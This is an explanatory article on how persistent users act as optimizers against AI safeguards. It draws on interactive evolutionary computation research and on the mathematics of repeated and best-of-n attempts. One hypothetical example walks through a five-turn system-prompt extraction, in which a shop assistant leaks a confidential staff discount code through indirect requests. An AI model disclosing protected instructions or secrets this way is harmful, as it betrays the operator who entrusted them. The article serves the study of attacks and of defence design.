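# Humans as the outer optimization loop in adversarial interactions with AI systems

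## What does it mean to treat a user as an optimizer?

People who do not get what they want from an AI system usually try again. They judge whether the reply came closer than the last one and word the next request accordingly. In computer science, an optimizer, or search, is a procedure that generates candidates, measures them, and uses the measurements to generate better ones. The term also fits these users, even those who write no code and have never thought of a conversation as a search.

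A user treated as an optimizer runs the *outer loop*, the repeated cycle of judging an output and deciding what to try next. The *inner loop* is the process within a single step that produces the candidate, such as a language model writing its reply. Interactive evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science, deliberately builds this arrangement, using a person's judgement in place of a computed score. In the adversarial case, the arrangement arises unplanned when a developer forbids certain outputs and a user who wants one of them keeps searching for a way to get it.

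### What the person is searching

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, less probable tokens come up more often, so two identical requests can get different replies. When a request is borderline, a token drawn early in the reply can determine whether the model answers or declines.

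Developers rely on a combination of safeguards, a strategy that the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, to refuse harmful requests and put classifiers (automated filters) around it. The company also looks for misuse offline and applies stricter rules to accounts it judges to be higher risk. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, that company can add instructions to the model's prompt in the middle of a conversation when a classifier flags possible abuse, and can act against an account after a pattern of violations. A persistent user is therefore searching for a way past a whole system, parts of which may change in response to the attempts.

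Filters also refuse or cut off some legitimate users, and each such case is a *false block*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set that model's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

An ordinary user has *black-box access*, which means they can send requests and see the responses but cannot inspect the model's parameters or internal states, as they could with white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box access that includes the model's numerical scores for possible outputs from access to the finished text alone. Someone using a public chat window almost always sees only the finished text.

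### Names for attacks, and units for counting them

A *jailbreak* is a request, or a series of requests, that lets a user get a model to do what its developer forbids. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works across many forbidden requests, and Anthropic considers these the most concerning.

*Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or operator. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It includes a user's own attempts to override the application designer's instructions, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower usage distinguishes jailbreakers, who are users working against the developer, from injectors, who are usually outsiders working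 against the user. An injector may never see what their planted text did, and then they can't run an optimization loop unless they can test on a copy of the system first.

*Red teaming* is attacking a system, with authority from its owner or a tester, to find its failures. A red-teamer takes the same steps as an attacker, so most of what researchers know about human search comes from people who had permission.

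An *attempt* is one try at a goal, a *turn* is one message with its reply, and a *session* is a linked series of turns. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, goals or scenarios on which an attack succeeds, and it means little unless whoever reports it states which. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. A reader who missed the "ten" would think the safeguards were far weaker against a single try than they are. Anthropic also considers the number of tries in a jailbreak severity scale that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under one of the scale's four criteria, a jailbreak is less severe if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and more severe if it works on the first or second try.

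### The four steps

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how a particular defence responds. Nasr and colleagues argue that most adaptive attacks on language models share one structure, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores the results, selects the best and updates the strategy. The paper describes this structure for four families of attacker.

| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
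|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Calculate which changes of token should make the forbidden reply more likely | Read off the model's own probabilities or loss | Keep the most promising replacements | Put them into the request and start again |
| Reinforcement learning | Let an attacking model write candidate requests | Compute a reward from the target's behaviour | Pick out the high-reward candidates | Adjust the attacking model's parameters |
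| Evolutionary search | Mutate or recombine earlier candidates, often with a language model's help | Rate them with a classifier or a judging model | Keep the high scorers | Refresh the pool of candidates |
| Human | Write or edit a request | Read the outcome, or use an automatic check | Keep the most promising attempts | Reflect on how the defence behaved and change approach |

"The Attacker Moves Second" uses attacks from all four families to break twelve published defences, fully or substantially, and argues that a defence is not robust if it fails against any one version of the loop.

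The parts of an optimizer have counterparts in a user's behavior, but a user makes far fewer queries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known gradient attack, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 queries in all, to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens. No one types that many messages. To the extent that people make up for this, they do so by changing more at each step. A person can abandon an entire approach in one message, and learns far more from a refusal that includes a reason than from a number.

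The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran to represent human attackers clearly showed all four steps. Competitors typed injections into a text box and submitted them one at a time. They watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and an automatic check showed whether they had tricked it. The prize formula deducted points for every token used, so competitors who had succeeded picked their best entry and kept trimming it. In evolutionary terms, the goal of tricking the agent and the prize formula were both part of the *fitness*, the measure that decides whether a candidate survives for further variation.

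A reinforcement-learning attack stores what it has learned in the attacking model's parameters, whereas a person stores it in memory and perhaps in notes. The person keeps that knowledge after the session ends, but the target model normally starts the next session with no information from the last one, unless the operator has arranged to carry some over.

### A discount code in five turns

Suppose an online shoe shop puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt, the text the shop places before every conversation, includes a staff discount code so that the assistant can help employees who have mistyped it. It also includes a rule never to reveal the code. A customer wants to pay less for a pair of boots.

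On the first turn, the customer asks outright for a discount code. The AI system replies that staff codes are confidential. The request has failed, so the customer keeps none of its wording, but they have learned that staff codes exist.

In the second turn, the customer stops asking for the code and asks which discounts the shop offers and to whom. The reply lists a seasonal sale, a student rate and 20% off for employees, which is more useful to the customer than the first reply. The customer now believes that the rule covers the code but not information about the discounts, so they keep asking about the discounts.

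In the third message, the customer narrows the subject to how the staff discount works at the checkout. The reply describes the box on the payment page and mentions that the code has eight characters and starts with the shop's initials. This reply is the closest result so far, so the customer builds on it.

The customer then goes straight on to ask for the other characters. The fourth reply is a flat refusal, much like the first. The customer discards this step, goes back to talking about the checkout, and concludes that saying they want the code triggers the refusal.

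On the fifth turn, the user keeps the topic but changes the form of the request, asking for a sample of a completed payment page. The sample has the code in its box.

NIST calls this kind of leak prompt extraction. The customer needed no technical knowledge, only a way to score replies by degree. If they had judged each reply only by whether it contained the code, the first four turns would all have scored zero, and the scores would not have helped them choose what to try next. They used the partial disclosures on the second and third turns to make that choice.

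The user may still be wrong about why the request worked. Replies vary by chance, and the blunt question from the first turn might have produced the code one time in fifty, so a single success doesn't show that the successful request was better. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. It is one in five if each message counts, and 100% if the whole conversation counts as one attempt.

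### Repeating, choosing and rewriting

A user in the full outer loop does three things that are easy to confuse. *Repeating* means sending the same request again in the hope of a different output. *Choosing* means comparing outputs and keeping the best. *Rewriting* means changing the request. Each can also occur alone, and each exploits something different.

A user who repeats a request exploits the randomness of the inner loop. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A separate model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, labels varied for 5% to 12% of requests, which Larsen attributes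 to small numerical differences in the hardware's arithmetic and inconsistent labelling.

These figures count a move from refusal to partial answer as a change, so they do not mean that a quarter of refusals give way if someone asks often enough. Full compliance was rarest at the highest temperature, at 3.0%. Replies were also less stable where the rule was unclear. Among requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than sixteen of the twenty replies agreed, while none of the fifteen requests about self-harm were. Larsen tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters without outside filters, so the rates may not carry over to large commercial systems, but the mechanism probably does wherever replies involve a random draw. It works most cleanly in a fresh session, because in the same conversation the first refusal becomes part of the input and the second request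 is no longer quite the same.

Rewriting without choosing between drafts looks quite different, and the best evidence on it comes from permitted tasks. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models in twelve-turn conversations on research ideas, programming problems and difficult mathematics, with fifty tasks of each. A script supplied the user's messages. After the first answer, each message contained the model's previous output and an instruction, either vague ("improve it") or specific, such as to explain each step in more detail. Each new draft replaced the old one, whether or not it was better.

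Much of the later output stagnated or drifted. By the end of its idea sessions, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was almost entirely repeating phrases it had already used, and under one instruction its answers grew to more than sixteen times their original length. In programming, the stronger models did best on the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 had a 90% pass rate under one instruction, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew more than fortyfold. The experiment's design may explain part of the drop in pass rates, because the model no longer saw the original problem after the first turn and could easily lose track of what the tests required. A real user would normally leave the problem in view and would probably go back to the version that worked.

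In mathematics, by contrast, Llama's accuracy, averaged over the instructions, rose from 6.9% on the first turn to 40.5% on the twelfth, and most new correct solutions appeared from the eighth turn on. Results varied widely by instruction. Accuracy reached about 82% when the model was told to elaborate, but ended near 22% when it was asked for an alternative method. The model answered 46 of the 50 problems correctly on at least one turn. The script could not take advantage of this because it never compared drafts or instructions. A person who noticed that elaboration was working and kept asking for it would have captured most of the gain, but would have needed some way to recognize a correct answer, which is difficult in hard mathematics. Someone seeking a discount code can check the result more easily, by trying the code at the checkout.

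Ordinary users routinely judge a model's replies and ask for better ones. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, the user built on earlier replies to refine the work, and those conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to include a challenge to the model's reasoning. The sample excluded single exchanges and small talk, so the share across all uses must be lower, and Anthropic thinks the users sampled leaned towards early adopters. Even so, a defence that reacted to persistence alone could wrongly block people doing ordinary work, such as polishing a cover letter, and it would probably encounter far more of them than people seeking a forbidden answer.

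## What does interactive evolutionary computation teach about people steering a search?

Long before modern chatbots, computer scientists were studying people who judge an output and ask for a better one. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program shows a person several candidates, the person picks the ones they like, and the program derives new candidates from those. Most participants in this research wanted a picture, a colour or a sound, and nothing was designed to stop them from getting it. The experiments are still relevant to the adversarial case because they recorded how many candidates people could judge before they tired, and how much it helped to edit candidates as well as choose between them.

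### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that imitates breeding. Suppose the goal is the colour white. Computers usually store a colour as 24 binary digits, eight each for the amounts of red, green and blue, and white is a string of 24 ones. A program can get there without any instructions about which digits to change:

1. The program creates a *population*, such as sixteen random strings, which appear on the screen as sixteen arbitrary colours.
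2. It calculates the fitness of each string. Brightness would do here, which is the sum of the red, green and blue values. Each runs from 0 to 255, so the maximum is 765.
3. It selects parents at random, with the odds in favour of the fitter strings.
4. It creates offspring that differ from their parents. *Crossover* joins the first part of one parent's string to the last part of another's, and *mutation* flips an occasional digit.
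5. The offspring become the next generation, and the program goes back to step 2.

*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) distinguishes the *genotype*, the coded information, from the *phenotype*, what the code produces. In the example, the string is the genotype and the visible colour is the phenotype. Selection acts on phenotypes and variation acts on genotypes, and equally small changes to a genotype can have very different effects on the phenotype. Flipping the first digit of the red value changes it by 128, while flipping the last changes it by 1, which nobody would notice.

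Selection helps only if offspring tend to resemble their parents. *Heritability* is the share of a selected candidate's advantage that carries over to its offspring. If mutation scrambled the whole string every time, heritability would be zero and the program would do no better than drawing colours at random. Sims notes that large random changes are less likely to be improvements, but that evolution needs some of them to reach more complex forms.

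### Putting a person in place of the formula

People can judge whether an image is attractive or a hearing-aid setting is comfortable, but nobody has a reliable formula for either. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines the field as evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function, and traces it to the biologist Richard Dawkins. In 1986, he described a program that drew branching, insect-like figures, or "biomorphs", from a small set of numerical genes. The user picked a figure by eye, the program mutated its genes to produce a new set of figures, and the user picked again.

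Sims used the same approach to grow three-dimensional plants from 21 genetic parameters. A user setting these by hand would struggle to predict what any combination would produce. With evolution, the user only had to compare finished plants and didn't need to understand the parameters. Sims later turned the method into a public exhibit, *Genetic Images* (1993), in which visitors chose which images on 16 video screens would survive.

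Takagi's 2001 survey of interactive evolutionary computation covered about 250 papers on subjects including music, product design and hearing-aid fitting. In one group of studies, people lit a computer-generated figure to create a particular impression, either by hand or with interactive evolution. Evolution helped people with little or no design experience but made no significant difference for experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted and how to get it.

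Even where a computed score is available, it can be a poor substitute for a person's judgment. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Hall and Yaman (2024) evolved abstract art in two ways, each starting from the same 15 images and running for 25 generations. In one version, five people rated every image from 1 to 10, and the average was its fitness. In the other, a neural network trained on people's ratings of photographs scored the images. Scores rose in both versions. Hall and Yaman then asked 31 other people to choose between evolved and random images. They preferred the human-rated images to random ones 60% of the time, and the network-scored images 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The comparison used only ten images from each version, and the five raters often disagreed, in at least one case by the full range of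 the scale.

### Who innovates and who selects

Evolutionary systems can be classified by who innovates (creates new variants) and who selects. The names in the table refer to genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm that includes the colour program above.

| System | Who innovates | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | Computer | Computer |
| Interactive genetic algorithm | Computer | Person |
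| Human-based genetic algorithm | Person | Person |

The human-based type began with text. On Free Knowledge Exchange, a web forum that opened in 1998, members answered questions, combined or replaced earlier answers, and judged the results. Cheng and Kosorukoff (2004) write in *Interactive One-Max Problem* that people had to combine the answers because nobody knew how to make a computer do it in natural language. Language models can now do this, and some of the evolutionary attacks that Nasr and colleagues describe use them for it.

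A chat user fits best in the last row, because they both rewrite the request and judge the reply. The request is the genotype and the reply is the phenotype. The fit is not exact, because some of the variation comes from the model, which writes the reply with partly random wording. But chat users write a genotype with every message, unlike the users of Sims's program, who never had to look at one.

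Cheng and Kosorukoff compared choosing alone with choosing and editing. They asked ten people with no background in evolutionary computation to reach white from sixteen random colours. In the choose-only version, participants clicked on the colours they preferred, and the program strongly favoured those as parents. In the other version, each colour also had a slider that moved the crossover point or shifted the position of the mutated digits. Because people can't tell near-whites apart, any colour whose red, green and blue values were all at least 245 counted as white. Each person used both versions under two rules, one replacing the population all at once and the other gradually.

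| Replacement | Version | Generations needed | Seconds per generation | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Choose only | 27 | 5.5 | 147.6 |
| All at once | Choose and edit | 11 | 9.2 | 103.8 |
| Gradual | Choose only | 19 | 6.5 | 125.7 |
| Gradual | Choose and edit | 6 | 14.2 | 92.3 |

Editing cut the number of generations by more than half, but each generation took longer, so the total time fell by only about 30%. Everyone used the choose-only version before its editing counterpart, so practice may account for some of the gain, though tiredness would have reduced it.

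The sliders were also deliberately weak. Cheng and Kosorukoff left out ordinary controls such as brightness because some of them would have let people finish in one or two rounds, leaving nothing to compare. A chat user isn't limited this way and can replace the whole request at once. But a person trying to get past a safeguard often has to guess which change will help, whereas the effect of a brightness control is obvious.

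### User fatigue

*User fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention and consistency that limits how many candidates they can judge. In a 2001 survey, Takagi calls it the field's biggest remaining problem. Ordinary genetic algorithms tend to use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, according to Sims, whose interactive programs used 20 to 40 and bred from only one or two candidates at a time. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations. A person who judges 20 candidates in each of 20 generations makes 400 judgements, which is tiring work but a very small search by computer standards.

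The most basic remedy is to use small populations and short runs. This works better than one might expect, partly because evolutionary search often makes its fastest gains early. The target is also larger than in ordinary optimization, because users accept any output they can't distinguish from the ideal.

Researchers have also tried to make each judgement easier. Takagi reports that ratings on a scale of five or seven levels were less tiring than ratings out of 100. In simulations, the loss of precision slowed the search significantly only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most people would have stopped. Sounds and films are harder to judge than still images because users must compare each one with their memory of the others. In a speech-processing task, marking the best sound so far and letting users replay it helped. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking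 Evolutionary Algorithm*, proposed dropping ratings and treating a longer look as a sign of approval. They expected this to at least double the number of generations a person could manage, but they simulated the eye-tracker with a mouse and had no quantitative results.

A more ambitious remedy is to train a model on the user's ratings so that it can predict their choices. The program can then run many generations on its own and show the user only the most promising results. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, identifies two difficulties. One person supplies few ratings to learn from, and the meaning of a rating shifts as the candidates improve, so the same image may earn three points in one generation and two in the next. Takagi's group handled this shift by carrying some candidates over to the next generation and measuring how their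 ratings changed.

The group also tried borrowing models from earlier users, so that a new user wouldn't have to wait for their own. Preliminary tests suggested this would work for lighting and the design of microscopic machines, where people tend to agree, but not for logos, where tastes differ.

Success in simulation often failed to carry over to people. Takagi's 2001 survey describes a display that sorted candidates by predicted rating and a method that sped up the early generations. Both did well in simulations, but neither significantly reduced fatigue in tests with users. The results in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) may not carry over either, because the users were simulated. The program, which designs floor plans, shows just four options at a time, all fairly close to the user's last choice. It found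 plans that better suited the simulated users' taste while exploring less of the range of possible designs.

People got better results when they had more control. In a program for composing a likeness of a face, users could lock a feature that already looked right, such as the eyes, so that later mutations didn't change it. Each step took 30% longer, but according to Takagi the search finished sooner and the faces came significantly closer to the target. In the colour experiment, people also spent more time on each step and needed fewer steps.

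Another remedy is to divide the work among many people. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where users evolve images and publish the ones they like. Others can continue from those images, so the search doesn't have to end when one person tires.

### Shoes, faces and a restricted generator

Users also waste less effort if the program can't produce nonsense. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) achieved this with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training on photographs of shoes, for example, the generator turns almost any list of random numbers into something that looks like a shoe. Similar lists usually give similar images, so heritability is high.

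The program in the experiment generated each image from a list of 20 numbers, its genotype. It displayed 20 images at a time, and the user selected any they wanted to keep. It then mixed numbers from pairs of selected images, added random changes whose size the user set with a slider, and included two new images to maintain variety.

Sixteen volunteers practised on chairs and then did two tasks, each lasting at least ten generations. They tried to recreate a shoe they chose from images the system had generated, and a face from any public-domain photograph or a picture of their own. On average, they rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces.

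Afterwards, the volunteers looked through all their selections in random order and picked the best one. For shoes, the best image came on average 56% of the way through the run. Many people had come close within a few generations and then spent the rest of the session choosing between near-identical shoes. For faces, the best image came 79% of the way through, which suggests most people stopped while the search was still making progress.

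Bontrager and colleagues suggest that people are less particular about shoes than about faces. It probably also mattered that the target shoe had come from the generator itself, so the volunteers knew it could be produced. They had no such guarantee for the face, and selection can't find an image that the generator is unable to make. The study had no comparison group with an unrestricted generator, so it doesn't show how much the restriction helped the volunteers.

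The volunteers arrived at different strategies without instruction. More than half collected separate traits, keeping one image for its hair and another for the shape of the face until the program combined them. A quarter chose the closest overall likeness. Two people added traits one at a time, settling on one and then waiting for the next to appear alongside it. Many asked for a way to save their best image, since the program mutated even the images they had selected and sometimes lost a good one. They also wanted to request a new batch of random images without losing what they had found.

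### How far the comparison with a chat user holds

Published research has partly connected evolutionary search to attacks on AI. Nasr and colleagues say that human attackers and evolutionary algorithms follow the same four steps. Hall and Yaman cite earlier work that evolved artificial fingerprints, each meant to match as many people as possible, although a computer scored them. The more detailed comparison with a chat user is an inference from experiments on images, colours and sounds, where no participant was trying to get past a safeguard.

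Subjective scoring carries over well to adversarial interactions with AI systems. The customer in the shoe-shop example had to judge by feel whether a partial answer was a step forward. Like the people in Takagi's studies, such a user has no absolute scale and mostly compares each reply with recent ones. The target is also a range of answers, since someone who wants a forbidden explanation will usually accept many different wordings.

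Chat users work with small samples too, usually reading one reply at a time, so their task is closer to judging sounds than to scanning a grid of images. Long replies presumably make it more tiring. Users can scroll back to the best reply so far, much as they would return to a marked favourite.

Fatigue should therefore limit chat users as well, but the usual maximum of 10 or 20 generations doesn't predict how many messages an attacker will send. People often judged about twenty candidates per generation and generally had little at stake. Someone who expects money or prestige from a jailbreak may keep going for much longer. Attackers can also share what they find, as Picbreeder's users do, or have an AI system write candidates.

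The comparison fails on the generator's role. An image generator has no safeguards against the user's goal, and restricting it to plausible shoes helps someone who wants a shoe. A chat model's training also spares the user gibberish, but the developer has trained it to withhold some outputs that an attacker wants. The attacker is therefore more like the volunteers who worked with faces, who couldn't be sure they could reach their target. Safeguards may also change during the search, whereas Bontrager and colleagues kept their generator fixed.

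Refusals make selection difficult. In a grid of twenty images, one is nearly always slightly closer to the goal than the rest, even if all of them are poor. But a person who gets the same flat refusal to five different requests has no basis for ranking them. In optimization terms, there is almost no gradient, so the user can't tell which changes would lead toward the goal. They can only guess or retreat to a milder request that gets an informative answer.

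Earlier turns in a chat also affect later replies, whereas a picture rejected in an image-evolution program has no effect on how the generator draws the next one. A refusal stays in the model's input and can make the next reply more guarded, while a partial answer can make the rest easier to get. The same request may therefore work well at one point in a conversation and badly at another, which makes it harder for the user to tell whether a new wording was better or merely came at a better moment. Starting a fresh session removes the refusals, along with any helpful context the user had built up.

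Finally, a chat user can type a new idea, whereas most interactive evolution programs offer only random variations on what the user has already chosen. Even the editing tools in the colour experiment only adjusted the computer's own changes. The customer in the shoe shop succeeded by asking for a sample payment page. Small random changes to "give me the code" would have been very unlikely to produce that request, but a person who knows what happens at a checkout could think of it in one step.

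## How quickly could selection find a rare failure in principle?

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to a request once in a million replies. Someone who keeps resending the request will probably give up long before seeing that answer, but someone who compares the replies and builds on the best one could, under ideal conditions, reach it after reading a few dozen. Simple arithmetic explains this difference and why it may be much smaller in real searches.

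### Blind repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which p is 1%. Although the safeguard doesn't weaken between attempts, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success, and 400 have a 98% chance.

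If each attempt has a small probability p of triggering the failure, it takes about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) ÷ p attempts to have an even chance of triggering it at least once. If p is one in a million, that is about 693,000 attempts. A person who sent a request every 30 seconds for eight hours a day would need nearly two years to make that many.

The same formula applies to mistakes in scoring. If an automatic check wrongly reports success 1% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 60% chance of reporting at least one false success in 90 attempts. For a one-in-a-million failure, such a check would report about 10,000 false successes for every real one.

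The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that attempts don't affect each other. These assumptions are most realistic for a script that opens a new session for each attempt, and less so for a person in one long conversation.

### Choosing the best of several replies

Now suppose the person reads n replies and keeps the one that seems closest to the goal. They can keep a forbidden answer only if at least one of the replies contains it, which has a probability of at most n × p. Choosing one of eight replies therefore makes any particular result at most eight times as likely. In information theory, this is a gain of up to log2 n bits, or three bits for eight replies, since each bit is a doubling.

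This gain depends on how the person scores the replies. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), choosing the highest-scoring of n replies multiplies a reply's probability by n × F^(n − 1), where F is the share of replies that score no higher. With eight replies, the multiplier is almost 8 for replies near the top of the range but only about 0.06 for a median reply. A person who scores a forbidden answer as mediocre would therefore make it rarer by choosing this way.

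The average shift is also smaller than the maximum. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the multiplier over the replies that the person keeps. Several earlier papers gave its value as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.7 bits for eight replies. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper limit, and the true value can be much lower. For example, if a model has only two equally likely replies, choosing the better one can never add more than one bit, however many replies the person reads.

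Choosing once among eight replies raises a one-in-a-million probability to at most eight in a million, which is still very rare. But the gains can multiply if the person builds on the chosen reply and chooses again. Six rounds multiply the probability by at most 8^6, or about 262,000, which raises it to 26% at best. Seven rounds allow a factor of about 2.1 million, so the search needs at least seven rounds, or 56 replies, to make success likely.

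| Replies compared in each round | Fewest rounds for a one-in-a-million target | Replies read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 | 7 | 56 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 |

Larger batches take fewer rounds but require more reading. A chat user who compares each new reply with the best one so far roughly matches the top row, taking many small steps.

Biologists have studied a similar limit in living populations. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a general bound on how much information selection can add to a population per generation.

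### What the minimum assumes

Selection can reach the seven-round minimum only if partial successes are visible. A one-in-a-million target is about as hard to guess as a hidden string of 20 binary digits, which has 1,048,576 possibilities. If a player learns after each guess how many digits are right, they can change one digit at a time, keep the changes that raise the count, and finish within 21 guesses. If they learn only whether the whole string is right, they will need about half a million guesses on average, even if they never repeat one.

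Computer scientists call the version with a visible count OneMax, and the colour-matching experiment by Cheng and Kosorukoff was a form of it. *Fast Mutation in Crossover-based Algorithms* (2020) cites a proof that any search relying only on comparisons between candidates needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to the length of the string, so no such search could do dramatically better than changing one digit at a time. A user who receives partial disclosures faces something like OneMax, but one who receives identical refusals has to guess the whole string.

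Gains must also carry over to the next round. If someone picks the best of eight replies but then sends the original request again in a new session, the next eight replies come from the same distribution as the first eight. After seven such rounds, the person has read 56 replies and had at most a 56-in-a-million chance of seeing the target.

The minimum doesn't apply when a user types a new request, because that changes what the model is likely to write, while choosing only selects from what it has already written. For example, the minimum doesn't limit how much more likely the discount code became once the shoe-shop customer asked for a sample payment page.

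The limit still applies when a person comes up with the requests, but the starting success rate is different. If one in twenty of the requests that would occur to someone gets through, their search starts from that rate, even if the original wording works only once in a million times. This is probably the main reason skilled attackers need far fewer messages than automated searches that make small random changes.

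A person can also learn more from replies than which one is best. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) shows that an algorithm using only the rank order of m candidates can get at most log2(m!) bits from it. Ranking eight candidates therefore gives up to 15.3 bits, compared with three for naming the best, and the text of a reply can contain far more.

### When gains carry over poorly

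Plant and animal breeders have long faced the problem that offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage. They estimate progress with the breeder's equation:

**gain = heritability × selection differential**

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. If a grower breeds from plants that are 10 centimetres taller than average, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation should be about 3 centimetres taller.

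To apply this to prompts, suppose a person's scores for replies follow a normal distribution. The best of eight random draws averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and only one draw in a million is more than 4.75 above it. Dividing 4.75 by the gain per round gives the number of rounds until the average reply scores as high as the original one-in-a-million reply.

| Heritability | Gain per round, in standard deviations | Rounds needed | Replies read |
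|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 34 | 272 |
| 0 | 0 | No progress | No progress |

The best reply in a batch would usually reach that level before the average reply does, in about the sixth round if heritability is 0.5 and the 25th if it is 0.1. The slower search would still take longer than the 10 or 20 generations that Takagi gives as the usual maximum for people judging images and sounds.

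With a heritability of 1, the breeder's equation gives four rounds, fewer than the minimum of seven, because the two calculations define the target differently. The minimum applies to a result that would still be one in a million if the person chose at random in every round. The breeder's equation assumes fresh variation around each new parent, so even random choices would gradually drift from the starting point and reach the target more often than once in a million tries. It is a coincidence that both calculations give seven rounds at a heritability of 0.5.

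Heritability can be low because a reply's score depends on luck as well as on the request's wording. If wording and luck each account for half of the variation in scores, and the next round preserves the wording's full advantage, heritability is 0.5. Sending each wording four times and averaging the scores would raise it to 0.8. But people would have to read four times as many replies, and progress per round would rise by only about a quarter, because averaging also narrows the spread of scores. Heritability can also be low if small edits often destroy whatever made a request work.

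The equation also assumes that every round offers as much variety as the last. If the spread of scores shrank by 30% each round, a search with a heritability of 0.5 could gain at most 2.4 standard deviations in total, roughly the level of a one-in-a-hundred reply. Two-thirds of that gain would come in the first three rounds.

The gains in an early experiment on automated prompt search levelled off at about that point. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose instructions for language tasks, such as rewriting sentences in the passive. A program scored the instructions on examples and kept the best, and the model then wrote similar ones. The pool of instructions improved over successive rounds, but its quality seemed to stabilise after three, and the top-scoring instruction tended to stay the same. On six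 tasks, the extra rounds helped slightly where a single round had fallen short of human-written instructions, and made little difference elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they enlarged a single batch from 4 candidates to 128, and performance reached human level at 64. The plateau may have occurred partly because asking for similar instructions limits variety, and partly because the first batches were already good. The tasks had no safeguards and the models date from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about when an attacker's search would level off.

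### Why measured success curves flatten

Even without selection, repeated attempts often succeed more slowly than the formula for a single goal would suggest. Researchers usually report the average success rate across many goals, some much harder than others. The easy goals are achieved first, so later attempts are left with the hard ones.

In a hypothetical test, each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success for a third of the goals, 1 in 1,000 for another third and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. Ten attempts per goal would achieve 22% of the goals on average, 100 would achieve 37%, 1,000 would achieve 55% and 10,000 would achieve 70%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, even though the chance of still having failed at any given goal falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

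Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from two earlier projects. One had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia family of small language models. The other had made up to 10,000 jailbreak attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, using models from several leading companies. On each problem or request, performance improved exponentially, as the formula predicts. The averages mostly followed a power law instead:

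**−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)**

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once most attempts succeed, the left-hand side is close to the share of goals still unachieved. A larger b means faster progress.

For mathematics, b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. For the text jailbreaks that fitted the pattern, it ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the left-hand side therefore takes about 15 times as many attempts against Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many against GPT-4o mini.

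The fitted constants for Gemini 1.5 Pro imply success on about 3% of the requests with 10 attempts, 14% with 100, 34% with 1,000 and 55% with 10,000. If every request had been equally difficult, a 3% success rate after 10 attempts would have implied about 95% after 1,000. These models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of mixing easy and hard requests doesn't depend on the model.

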